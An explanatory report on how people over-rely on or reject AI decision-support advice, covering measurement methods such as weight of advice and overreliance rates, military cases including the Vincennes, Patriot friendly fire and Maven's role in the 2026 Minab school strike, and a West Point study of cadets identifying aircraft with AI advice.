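# How AI decision-support tools affect human judgement and leadership decisions, and how training studies measure the effect

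## What AI decision support is, and how reliance on it is measured

A decision-support system (DSS) is software that offers a recommendation, ranking or prediction, which a person may accept or reject. Examples include programs that mark suspicious patches on medical scans and programs that show loan officers a risk score. Armed forces use such systems to tell friendly units from hostile ones, route troops and supplies, and set priorities for medical care, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). In all these cases a person makes the final decision, and much law and policy depends on this. For example, the European AI Act calls for human oversight where the stakes are high, as *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) notes.

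Studies have to test whether a person adds anything to an AI tool's recommendations. A person who accepts every recommendation adds no judgement of their own, and the tool is of no use to them if they reject them all. Most people accept some recommendations and reject others, and researchers want to know which ones they accept, which they reject, and whether they are right more often than they would be alone.

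A DSS can enter a decision at three points. It can find information, as Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva systems do by pooling battlefield sensor data for officers to query. It can frame the options, as when software drafts several courses of action (the candidate plans that a military staff prepares) for a commander to choose from. Or it can recommend a single answer, such as "hostile aircraft" or "malignant". People can at least compare a single answer with their own view, but they may never learn what the software left out of a filtered set of reports or a list of three finished plans. Even so, a 2010 review by the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey found that the risk of over-acceptance is higher when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports analysis. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses that review. Nearly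 all the measures described below apply to single recommendations.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and calibrated reliance

Automation bias means relying on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants, instead of checking for oneself. It produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, the person acts on wrong advice from the aid. In an omission error, the person fails to act because the aid raised no alert. For example, if no alarm sounds, a pilot on autopilot may miss a slow drift in altitude even though the altimeter shows it.

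In the classic demonstration of commission errors, from 1992, Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire, and gave some of them an automated checklist that wrongly advised shutting down the healthy engine. The cockpit instruments contradicted this advice, but 75% of those pilots followed it. Among pilots using a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. The usual military example is the US Army's Patriot missile system, whose operators shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

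Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject advice because it comes from an algorithm, even when it is the better guide. The crew of the USS Vincennes erred in this direction in 1988 when they shot down an Iranian airliner that their combat system had identified correctly.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that following wrong advice counts as automation bias only if there was contrary evidence that someone with the right expertise could have recognised with reasonable effort. If there was nothing to check, or no time to check it, the error has another cause. The paper also separates a weak form, in which the person never looks at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the person looks at it and follows the machine anyway. The weak form resembles negligence. A reminder to "check the instruments" will do little to prevent the strong form, which is a kind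 of deference, because the person has already checked them.

Algorithm aversion needs a similar test, because a person who rejects good advice from software might have rejected the same advice from a colleague. To show aversion in the strict sense, a study must compare how people respond to identical advice when it is labelled as coming from a machine and when it is labelled as coming from a human.

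Researchers judge both failings against the standard of calibrated reliance, which means following advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. The same person can show both failings in one afternoon.

### Why people defer

The oldest explanation is that accepting a recommendation saves the effort of checking. Psychologists call the general habit of handing a mental task to a tool cognitive offloading. In an experiment that fits this account, Lyell and colleagues had 120 final-year medical students use a simulated electronic prescribing system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice increased commission errors by 65.8% and omission errors by 33.3%, compared with no decision support. The experimenters attributed the commission errors partly to students looking up less of the information that would have exposed the bad advice.

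A second explanation is that people come to trust an aid that has been accurate in the past. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid of constant high accuracy than with one whose accuracy varied. People who work with a very reliable aid get out of the habit of checking it, so they are poorly prepared for the rare case in which it fails.

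People can trust a decision aid before they have seen how well it performs. Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2002 that most participants expected an automated aid to do far better than a human one before they had worked with either. In a lie-detection experiment, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants could switch to an AI adviser's guess when it differed from their own. Without information about the adviser's accuracy, they switched equally often for a poor, a middling and a good adviser. Once they had that information, they relied less on the two worse advisers and just as much as before on the best, which suggests they had initially assumed the adviser was good.

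Researchers have long argued over whether people rely on automation to save effort or because they trust it, and the two explanations are hard to separate. Skitka and colleagues, who favour the effort explanation, found only a weak link between believing that computers are superior and making commission errors. In their earlier work, the same belief had strongly predicted compliance, but there all the relevant data was visible. A reasonable interpretation is that beliefs about the machine matter most when its advice is easy to check, and that effort becomes the main influence when checking takes more work.

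The effort of checking does not fully explain reliance on AI advice. In a trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), players first judged from a partner's record whether that partner would cooperate, so they had already done the checking and formed a view before any advice. Among players who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% cooperated when they received no advice, and 44% did when advice labelled as coming from an AI recommended it. Advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

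A person who has little confidence in their own answer may be right to defer to an adviser they believe is better, so such deference is not necessarily a bias. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that the test should be the system's actual competence in the case at hand, whatever the user's confidence. In their example, a loan officer accepts a scoring model's assessment of a gig worker despite knowing that the model learned from data with few gig workers in it. Their argument works for that officer, who had a specific reason for doubt, but less well for users who have no such reason. A single bad outcome can't show which kind of case it was. Distinguishing sensible deference from bias requires many cases and a count of how often deferring helped and how often it hurt.

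The evidence that time pressure explains automation bias is mixed, though it is the explanation people usually give first. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice and with and without a time limit. In 560 estimates with advice, the experts abandoned their own view for the AI's 67 times. They became more accurate in 29 of those cases and replaced a correct evaluation with a wrong one in the other 38, about 7% of the 560. The time limit made the errors from these reversals larger but did not make the reversals more frequent. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, likewise hold that time limits, workload and stress can worsen or lessen the bias, depending on the task.

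There is less evidence for diffused responsibility, in which people who follow software can place some of the blame for a decision on it, and that evidence comes from reports on institutions rather than experiments. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many respondents did not regard risk-assessment tools as particularly reliable predictors of future behaviour, but still preferred to use them because doing so lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. American doctors who prescribe against the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that monitors prescriptions, risk being flagged as "overprescribers" and, in the worst case, losing their licence. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count either case as automation bias because nobody in them trusts the machine too much, although a judge who follows a tool out of caution reaches the same decision as one who trusts it.

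### Why people refuse

The best-known cause of aversion is a visible mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people who have seen an algorithm err tend to avoid it afterwards, even when it demonstrably outperforms human judgement. Together with the finding on highly accurate aids, this suggests that users check software too little while it makes no obvious mistakes, then abandon it after one conspicuous failure. Neither reaction reflects how accurate the software is over many cases.

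Moral stakes may be another cause. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that people are less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks, and adds that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer. When no answer can be shown to be correct, researchers cannot tell whether refusing the advice was a mistake, so the scores below do not apply.

Self-confidence also affects reliance. People give too much weight to their own estimate and too little to an adviser's, a habit known as advice discounting. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists two mechanisms that may work together. People anchor on their first estimate and adjust too little from it. They also know their own reasons but not the adviser's, so their own answer seems better founded than it is. Neither mechanism depends on the adviser being a machine, and researchers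 first documented the habit with human advisers. A good part of what looks like distrust of AI is therefore probably a general tendency to discount advice.

### First answer, advice, final answer

The standard experiment, called the judge-advisor system, comes from that older research on human advice. The "judge" is the person who decides, and in AI studies the software replaces the human advisor.

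1. The participant sees a case, such as a skin lesion or the outline of an aircraft, and records an answer.
2. The participant receives the advice. The experimenter knows the correct answer and has arranged for the advice to be wrong in some share of cases.
3. The participant keeps the first answer or changes it.

The design depends mostly on the first step, in which people answer before seeing the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that if researchers record only whether the final answer matches the advice, they cannot tell a person who was persuaded from one who already agreed. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also uses the first answer to calculate how well someone would do by combining it with the advice in the best possible way, which gives a benchmark for their actual result. In *From Trust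 to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether reliance was appropriate, and 20 used this sequence or a longer version.

The design has limitations. Because participants must form a view before seeing the advice, it rules out the form of automation bias in which a person never looks at the case. It also provides little evidence about omission errors, since the advice always arrives. People may defend an answer they have committed to, so the experiment could understate how much they would defer at a real workstation, where the recommendation is already on the screen. The results may also depend on the participants, who in 20 of the 22 experiments were novices, mostly online crowd workers, doing tasks in which they had no professional stake.

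For numerical estimates, the usual score is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* gives the example of someone who guesses that two cities are 400 km apart, hears 500 from an adviser, and settles on 450. The weight of advice is 50/100, or 0.5. A score of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully. Scores above 1, where the final answer overshoots the advice, occur in about 6% of cases, and researchers commonly reduce them to 1. When the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero, so researchers exclude the case.

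The weight of advice typically averages around 0.3. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested low quality, 37% towards neutral ones and 48% towards those described as good. So people respond modestly to an adviser's quality, or at least to the description of it. However, a mean of 0.3 could come from everyone moving 30% of the way towards the advice, or from three people in ten adopting it fully while seven ignore it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports this concern from earlier work by Soll and Larrick. The weight of advice also doesn't measure whether the advice was good.

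For yes/no decisions, two rates do take account of it. Both concern only the cases in which the first answer and the advice disagree.

- The overreliance rate is the share of cases in which a person who was right switches to wrong advice.
- The underreliance rate is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong keeps that answer against right advice.

Some papers, such as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), instead report "relative self-reliance" (one minus the overreliance rate) and "relative AI reliance" (one minus the underreliance rate).

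### One hundred decisions

The table shows how 100 yes/no decisions divide if the person alone is right in 70, the advice is right in 80, and their errors are independent. Independent means that the advice is equally likely to be wrong whether the person is right or wrong. The last column assumes an overreliance rate of 20% and an underreliance rate of 50%.

| First answer | Advice | Cases | Right in the end |
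|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 11.2 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 79.2 |

Always following the advice gives 80 right answers. Perfect selection, which means taking the advice only when it is right and the first answer is wrong, gives 56 + 14 + 24 = 94, since both are wrong in the other six cases. The person in the table gets 79.2 right, which is better than the 70 they would have got alone but slightly worse than the 80 from always following the advice. Keeping their first answer saved them from bad advice in 11.2 cases but lost them 12 in which the advice would have corrected them.

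This is not enough reason for the person to step aside, because their judgement adds a lot when the software performs worse than promised, even though it adds almost nothing otherwise. If the accuracy of the advice falls to 60%, as it might in a situation unlike those the software learned from, and the person's habits stay the same, blindly following the advice gives 60 right answers, while the person with advice gets 73.4.

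The same cases tend to be hard for people and software, so assuming that their errors are independent overstates how often one can correct the other. If the person erred in all 20 cases in which the advice was wrong, even perfect selection between the two would yield only 80 correct answers. Berger and colleagues found some evidence of this overlap in real data. When a person disagreed with an AI that was wrong, a second person who had not seen the advice gave the same answer as the AI 53% of the time.

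The two rates describe what happened but mix two different abilities. A person may switch at the wrong moments because they cannot tell good advice from bad, or because they seldom switch at all. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the two. Its measure of discrimination is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(switch rate when advice is right) − z(switch rate when advice is wrong)

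Here z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) about −1. Both switch rates again refer only to cases of disagreement. The person in the table switches to right advice in 50% of cases and to wrong advice in 20%, so d′ = 0 − (−0.84) = 0.84. Somebody who switches equally often either way has a d′ of zero, however much or little they switch. The general leaning has its own measure, the response bias c, which is minus half the sum of the same two z-values. In the example it is 0.42, and a positive value means reluctance to switch. (A rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite z-value, so a person with only a handful of disagreements is hard to score.)

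If the person's discrimination stays at 0.84 but their reluctance to switch is removed, so that c is zero, they would switch to right advice in 66% of cases and to wrong advice in 34%. They would finish with 81.2 right answers, which is more than they would get by following the advice blindly. The best leaning at this level of discrimination is even further towards the advice, because the advice is more accurate than the person. At that point they take right advice in 86% of cases and wrong advice in 59%, and get 82.3 right. The result is better even though the overreliance rate has risen from 34% to 59%, which would look very bad on its own. Training that only taught this person to resist bad advice could easily make their decisions worse. Experimenters have nevertheless focused more on overreliance. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported overreliance and 8 reported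 underreliance.

The example is close to what happens in practice. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements on matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and the likelihood that an offender would be arrested again. People and AI disagreed in about a third of cases. In those cases, people took the AI's advice 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. The overreliance rate was therefore 20%, as in the table, and the underreliance rate was 66%, which is worse. These rates would produce about 75 right answers in the example's 100 decisions. The figures are approximate, because for four of the ten datasets the researchers had to infer the switching by comparing groups with and without advice, but they show clearly enough that people in these tasks erred more by refusing good advice than by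 accepting bad advice.

Published rates are not always comparable, because researchers divide by different totals. An older convention counts every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as overreliance, even when the person began with the same wrong answer. By that count, the person in the table makes 8.8 such errors in the 20 cases with wrong advice, or 44%. Raees and Papangelis, in their appendix, divide by all disagreements, which gives 2.8 in 38, or 7%. The same behaviour can therefore be reported as 44%, 20% or 7% overreliance.

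### Trust ratings and behaviour

A much easier approach is to ask people how far they trust the system. Many studies do this, and the answers can help to explain behaviour, but they do not measure it. Trust is an attitude towards a system as a whole, whereas reliance is something a person does in individual cases. Raees and Papangelis describe how trust and reliance can differ. A user may report high trust in a system mainly because it tends to agree with them, and their decisions then show no reliance. Another user may trust a system very little and still have to use it. The judges who relied on risk tools they thought unreliable would score low on a trust questionnaire but high on a count of accepted recommendations.

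Even an honest and accurate trust score is not enough to measure calibrated reliance, because it is a single number and calibrated reliance depends on both how people respond to right advice and how they respond to wrong advice. Two officers could both rate a system seven out of ten while one accepts its wrong advice and the other accepts its right advice. In the West Point experiment, Kahn and colleagues found average trust scores of 0.61 among cadets and 0.59 among comparable members of the public, on a scale from 0 to 1, although the cadets changed their answers after advice much less often than the public did.

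## The Vincennes, the Patriot batteries and the 2026 Iran campaign

The best-known military accidents with automated aids involve two American air-defence systems, the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot. Both search the sky with radar, track what they find and guide missiles to a target. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues compare them because the machines work in much the same way, while the two services taught their people to use them very differently. Each system has settings that hand over more or less of the work:

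| What the software does | Aegis setting | Patriot setting | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows radar tracks | Manual identification | Manual identification | Labels each track as friendly, unknown or hostile |
| Labels the tracks | Identification doctrines | Automatic identification | Decides which tracks to engage |
| Picks out the threats | Auto SM | Semi-automatic engagement | Orders the launch |
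| Fires at threats that meet set criteria | Auto-Special | Automatic engagement | Can halt the engagement |

Only the last setting fires without a human command. In the others a person still decides, with more or less help.

### The airliner and the friendly aircraft

In 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian vessels when Iran Air Flight 655 took off. The crew had reason to expect an attack, because intelligence had warned of one that weekend and an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. According to Kahn and colleagues, later analysis found that the ship's Aegis system had worked correctly and had identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They shot down the airliner, killing nearly 300 people.

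Algorithm aversion describes this accident only loosely, because the Vincennes crew do not seem to have taken in the information at all. Under that much stress, even a crew with complete faith in Aegis might have misread the information. What "identified" means also depends on the Aegis setting. In the manual setting, Aegis supplies an aircraft's position, speed and transponder signals, and sailors choose the label. If the Vincennes was using that setting, its crew misread data. They went against a recommendation only if the software had labelled the aircraft itself.

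The Navy's procedures gave people a large part in identification. Several qualified sailors, both officers and enlisted, worked on each radar track, and they could do so by hand even when the system was in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe, which queries an aircraft's transponder, might be malfunctioning. It said that if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The manual appeared three years after the accident, so it is better evidence of the Navy's general outlook than of what the Vincennes crew had learned. Its rule made distrust of the equipment a reason to treat an aircraft as hostile, which shows that such distrust does not always make people more cautious.

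Patriot batteries were involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. One happened because a battery looked like an enemy missile system. In the other two, Patriot misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. Some of the incidents were clear commission errors, because the system was in its semi-automatic setting and a human operator confirmed the engagement after it showed a threat.

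Army guidance from 2002 had made automatic engagement the default, on the grounds that ballistic missiles leave operators very little time to decide. That is a good reason for speed against missiles but a much weaker one against aircraft, in airspace that friendly pilots also use. Critics said that training consisted of rote drills and gave operators little practice in judgement. Patriot had also done well in the 1991 Gulf War. The guidance, the training and this record left operators inclined towards "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", in the words of one assessment that Kahn and colleagues quote.

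The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and described a chain of human and machine failures, of which deference was only one. It found the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software poorly suited to the mission.

An organisation can evidently make its people more or less reliant on a machine, and each service's habits might have prevented the other's accident. A crew that trusted Aegis completely might not have shot down the airliner, and Patriot operators who identified each track by hand might have recognised friendly aircraft. But this comparison rests on a few accidents in different wars against different threats, and both systems have long records of successful service.

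### Maven and the pace of the Iran campaign

On 28 February 2026 the United States began an air and missile campaign against Iran, called Operation Epic Fury. Its planners used the Maven Smart System, a program made by the company Palantir. Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to sort drone footage by computer vision. The current system does much more, as described by Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and generates courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. Since late 2024 it has also included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which lets commanders produce lists of targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. (The Pentagon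 has since barred Anthropic, which had refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.)

So Maven influences a decision at all three points where a DSS can, by finding information, framing the options and making a recommendation. A commander who wants to verify the recommendation may have only Maven's own picture of the situation to check it against.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The White House later put the total at more than 13,000, or about 340 a day over the first 38 days. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that staff in past conflicts had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and that Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, said in a March briefing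 that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but planners drew up the list beforehand and many people worked on it at once, so this is not the time a reviewer had for each target. Officials did, however, tell the Los Angeles Times that the demand for an overwhelming first assault had shortened the time for finalising targets.

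### The school at Minab

On the first day of the campaign, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times counted more than 150 people killed, including at least 123 children, while Klare puts the total above 170. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and American files still listed the site as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful armed force.

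The change was visible in commercial satellite images. By 2017, they show walls and separate entrances dividing the school from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool not connected to the database that the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

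The age of the imagery cannot be the whole explanation, although press accounts usually blame outdated intelligence. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, but images from about 2019 should already have shown the walls and the playground, if they were sharp enough. Someone also had to check whether the label still matched the images.

The uncorrected entry went into Maven with other potential targets, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some Centcom staff had relied too much on Maven's AI. These staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. If the officials are right, this was an omission error, in which staff took the lack of a warning as a sign that the data was sound.

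Palantir replies that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence of a fault in its software. This is compatible with what the officials said, because a program can meet its contract while its users rely on it for a check it doesn't make. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the matter. If Maven had no comparable check in February, the staff could not judge the quality of the data from the lack of a warning.

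There were also fewer human checks. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No one from those teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts. Another optional procedure, target vetting, tests the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip this step for first-day strikes, but it is unclear whether Centcom used it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

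Officials have given different accounts of AI's part. In March 2026, some told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed human error in wartime. In May, Klare described AI's role as unclear. By September, officials close to the investigation were listing overreliance on AI among several causes, alongside old intelligence, a rushed timetable and the staff cuts. The March and September accounts could both be true, since the false label was years older than the campaign and people may still have trusted software to catch it. All these officials spoke anonymously. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* repeats the finding about AI and credits a Bloomberg investigation, but its wording is so close to the Los Angeles Times article that the two probably do not count as separate confirmation.

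The official findings remain unpublished. Reuters first reported on 5 March that an initial internal inquiry had found American forces likely responsible for the school strike. In July a group of Democratic senators demanded the results of the full investigation within a week (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). United Nations investigators reported in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". In the autumn, sources told The Straits Times that senior Pentagon officials intended to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, although officials had for months described it as nearly complete. On 22 November the Russian news site 72news.ru, drawing on The Atlantic, said that the causes were still not public (*Хуситы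 атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии*, 2026).

Jovchevski and colleagues' test for automation bias requires that contrary evidence was within reasonable reach. Whether it was in this case depends on the reviewer. An imagery specialist with an hour to spare could have seen the playground, but a reviewer with a few minutes, a file listing the site as a "naval facility" and no access to the 2019 note may have had nothing to weigh against the recommendation. Until the Pentagon discloses who saw what, nobody outside the investigation can tell which of these describes the people who approved the strike.

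### The Chinese cargo ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that the American military had come close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had prepared with AI. CNN cited four anonymous sources, and other outlets passed the story on. In the version given by Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the incident took place in the spring, during the war with Iran, and unfolded as follows:

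1. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.
4. Commanders prepared an armed boarding, and military aircraft took off.

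According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, officials caught the error when they examined the report more closely before the boarding. They found that AI had produced its contents and that the cargo was misidentified, and they halted the operation. The reason they looked again is not public. CNN's story does not explain how the analyst used the AI or how the error came to light, according to Keating (2026) in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*. CNN also could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific special operations command, the source of the original intelligence on the manifest, had issued a statement when Hindustan Times wrote.

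Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may be fair to the analyst, who accepted a conclusion that the chatbot had invented, but it does not fit the commanders, who received a report formatted like any other and treated it as a colleague's work. AI advice can end up in an ordinary document that does not identify its source, and the people who act on it then have no reason to apply whatever caution they keep for AI.

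The analyst's mistake, too, might have happened without a chatbot. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution and was once an Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident in an assessment and harder to see its sources. CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before and that the military had no common rules for catching AI mistakes when it identifies and selects targets.

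### Human approval and human judgement

On 16 September, two days before CNN's report, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. Critics at the hearing warned that targeting may now move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026). In the spring, Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, had said of the Iran campaign that human approval could become "a mere formality". The Israeli magazine +972 had reported that soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an Israeli targeting system.

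The military's position is that humans make the final decision. According to The Decoder's summary of American targeting doctrine, commanders decide whether to strike a target and must distinguish military from civilian objects. In March, Cooper likewise described AI tools as sifting data so that leaders can decide.

The doctrine establishes who has the authority to approve a strike and who is accountable for it afterwards, but it does not address the witnesses' concern about what that person contributes. A commander can have full authority over a list of targets without contributing anything to it.

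Approval rates would reveal little about whether reviewers catch mistakes. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains ten mistakes. A reviewer who finds and removes all ten approves 99% of the list, and one who reads nothing approves 100%, although the first has prevented every wrongful strike and the second none. To tell them apart, investigators would have to know which entries were wrong and whether the reviewer removed them. The military could estimate how often reviewers catch mistakes by placing known errors in a practice list, but it cannot learn this from the fact that a human signed off on each strike.

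### Why incidents cannot settle the question

Nobody knows how the same decisions would have turned out without the decision aid. The American military made serious targeting errors before Maven became central to its work. In August 2021 it misidentified a target in Kabul and killed ten civilians in a drone strike, and in Syria in the mid-2010s some target data was 10 or 20 years old. Comparing earlier wars with the Iran campaign would not isolate Maven's effect, because the number of strikes, the time for planning and the staff for protecting civilians also changed.

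An aid can also change how many decisions people make. Suppose a staff working by hand strikes 200 targets in a day and gets 1% wrong, while a staff with software strikes 1,000 and gets 0.5% wrong. The software halves the error rate, but wrongful strikes rise from two to five. These figures are invented, and no published data gives the real ones for Iran, but they show that someone who defends Maven's accuracy and someone who blames it for civilian deaths could both be right.

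The public record is also selective. The Minab strike became known because it killed so many children, and the Chinese ship incident became known because four people talked to CNN. When reviewers remove a bad target from a list or reject a good one, it goes unreported, so the known incidents cannot show how often either happens. The ship incident could be evidence for human review, since people stopped the operation in time, but it could equally be evidence that a false report can get close to causing an attack before anyone checks it.

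Even a complete record of one incident might not reveal its cause, because stale data, bad procedure and deference to software can all lead to the same wrongful strike. For Minab, each of these explanations implies something different about the reviewers and requires a different remedy.

| Explanation | What the reviewers did | Evidence that would support it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale data | Checked their file carefully and found nothing wrong | The file and images they had at the time | Connect the databases and update the entries |
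| Bad procedure | Omitted a check that the rules or the timetable did not require | Vetting records, staffing and time spent on each target | Make vetting compulsory and give it enough people and time |
| Deference | Ignored or overrode contrary evidence because Maven had recommended the site | Their own assessment from before they saw the recommendation | Change the training or the way the software presents its advice |

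The explanations can overlap, and the officials' account of Minab contains all three. Evidence for deference is the hardest to obtain, because staff in a real operation seldom have reason to write down their own judgement before they see the software's recommendation. Researchers can ask participants to do this in an experiment.

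## Aircraft identification by West Point cadets and the public in nine countries

In 2022 two American researchers, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, asked 9,000 adults to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, a simplified version of an air-defence operator's job. Following the standard sequence, participants gave a first answer, received advice and then gave a final answer. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test. Kahn and colleagues compared them with young people from the 2022 survey and concluded that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and about equally prone to algorithm aversion. The result on automation bias is well supported, although the study cannot establish that training produced it. The result on algorithm aversion probably comes from how the researchers counted.

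### One trial

Participants first learned to recognise an aircraft by three features: the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five clear pictures, with no time limit, and found out after each one whether they had been right. Then came ten test rounds, which ran as follows:

1. The participant had 10 or 7 seconds to label an aircraft as friendly or enemy. Some features were partly out of sight, and in the last five rounds, which were harder, one of the three was missing altogether.
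2. A "team member" offered its own identification. The screen described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. It also stated that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions, or that it was still being tested and trained.
3. The screen reminded the participant of the first answer, and the participant kept it or changed it.

The experiment randomized whether the advice came from an AI or a human, whether the adviser was fully tested, and whether the advice was right, which gave eight conditions. In a ninth, participants were told that the team could not be reached, and their first answer stood. Participants therefore received AI advice in about four of every nine rounds, and half of that advice was wrong.

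The advice was right half the time regardless of the label, so a "tested" AI was no more accurate than an untested one. Anyone who could identify more than half the aircraft correctly would have done best to ignore the advice. Participants could not have known this, because the screen showed how much testing an adviser had undergone but not how often it was right.

In the easier rounds, the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft. When the advice in those rounds was wrong, contrary evidence was therefore within reasonable reach, which is the condition Jovchevski and colleagues set for automation bias. However, the sample advice screen in the West Point study's appendix shows the advice, the reminder and the two options, but not the aircraft, so participants may have had to decide from memory.

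### AI knowledge and switching

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. The samples represented all adults, except in Russia and China, where they represented city dwellers. Earlier experiments on automation bias had mostly used small American samples, and many had tested only pilots.

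The researchers also scored each participant's "AI background" on a scale from 0 to 1. The score combined knowledge (two quiz questions), familiarity (how much people had heard or read about AI) and experience (programming, and use of applications they recognised as AI). Only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly, so the researchers gave knowledge half the weight of each of the other parts.

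People with the lowest AI background changed their answer after AI advice an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% of the time for people with a middling background and 16% for those at the top of the scale. For familiarity alone, the estimate rose more sharply, from 19% to 29%, then fell to 22%. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted this pattern, which they relate to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. They argue that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little rely on it too much, and those who know a lot are also aware of its limits.

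These figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they don't establish whether people in the middle of the scale, who switched more often, switched too often. An analysis in the study's appendix separates helpful switches from harmful ones among people who got no more than two of five answers right in practice. Among those with the least AI background, about half of the switches that followed AI advice corrected a mistake, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. Someone who guessed the first answer and then switched without regard to the quality of the advice would correct a mistake 50% of the time. People who know more about AI therefore seem to choose better when to switch, at least among those who are weak at the task, though the analysis leaves out everyone who refused good advice.

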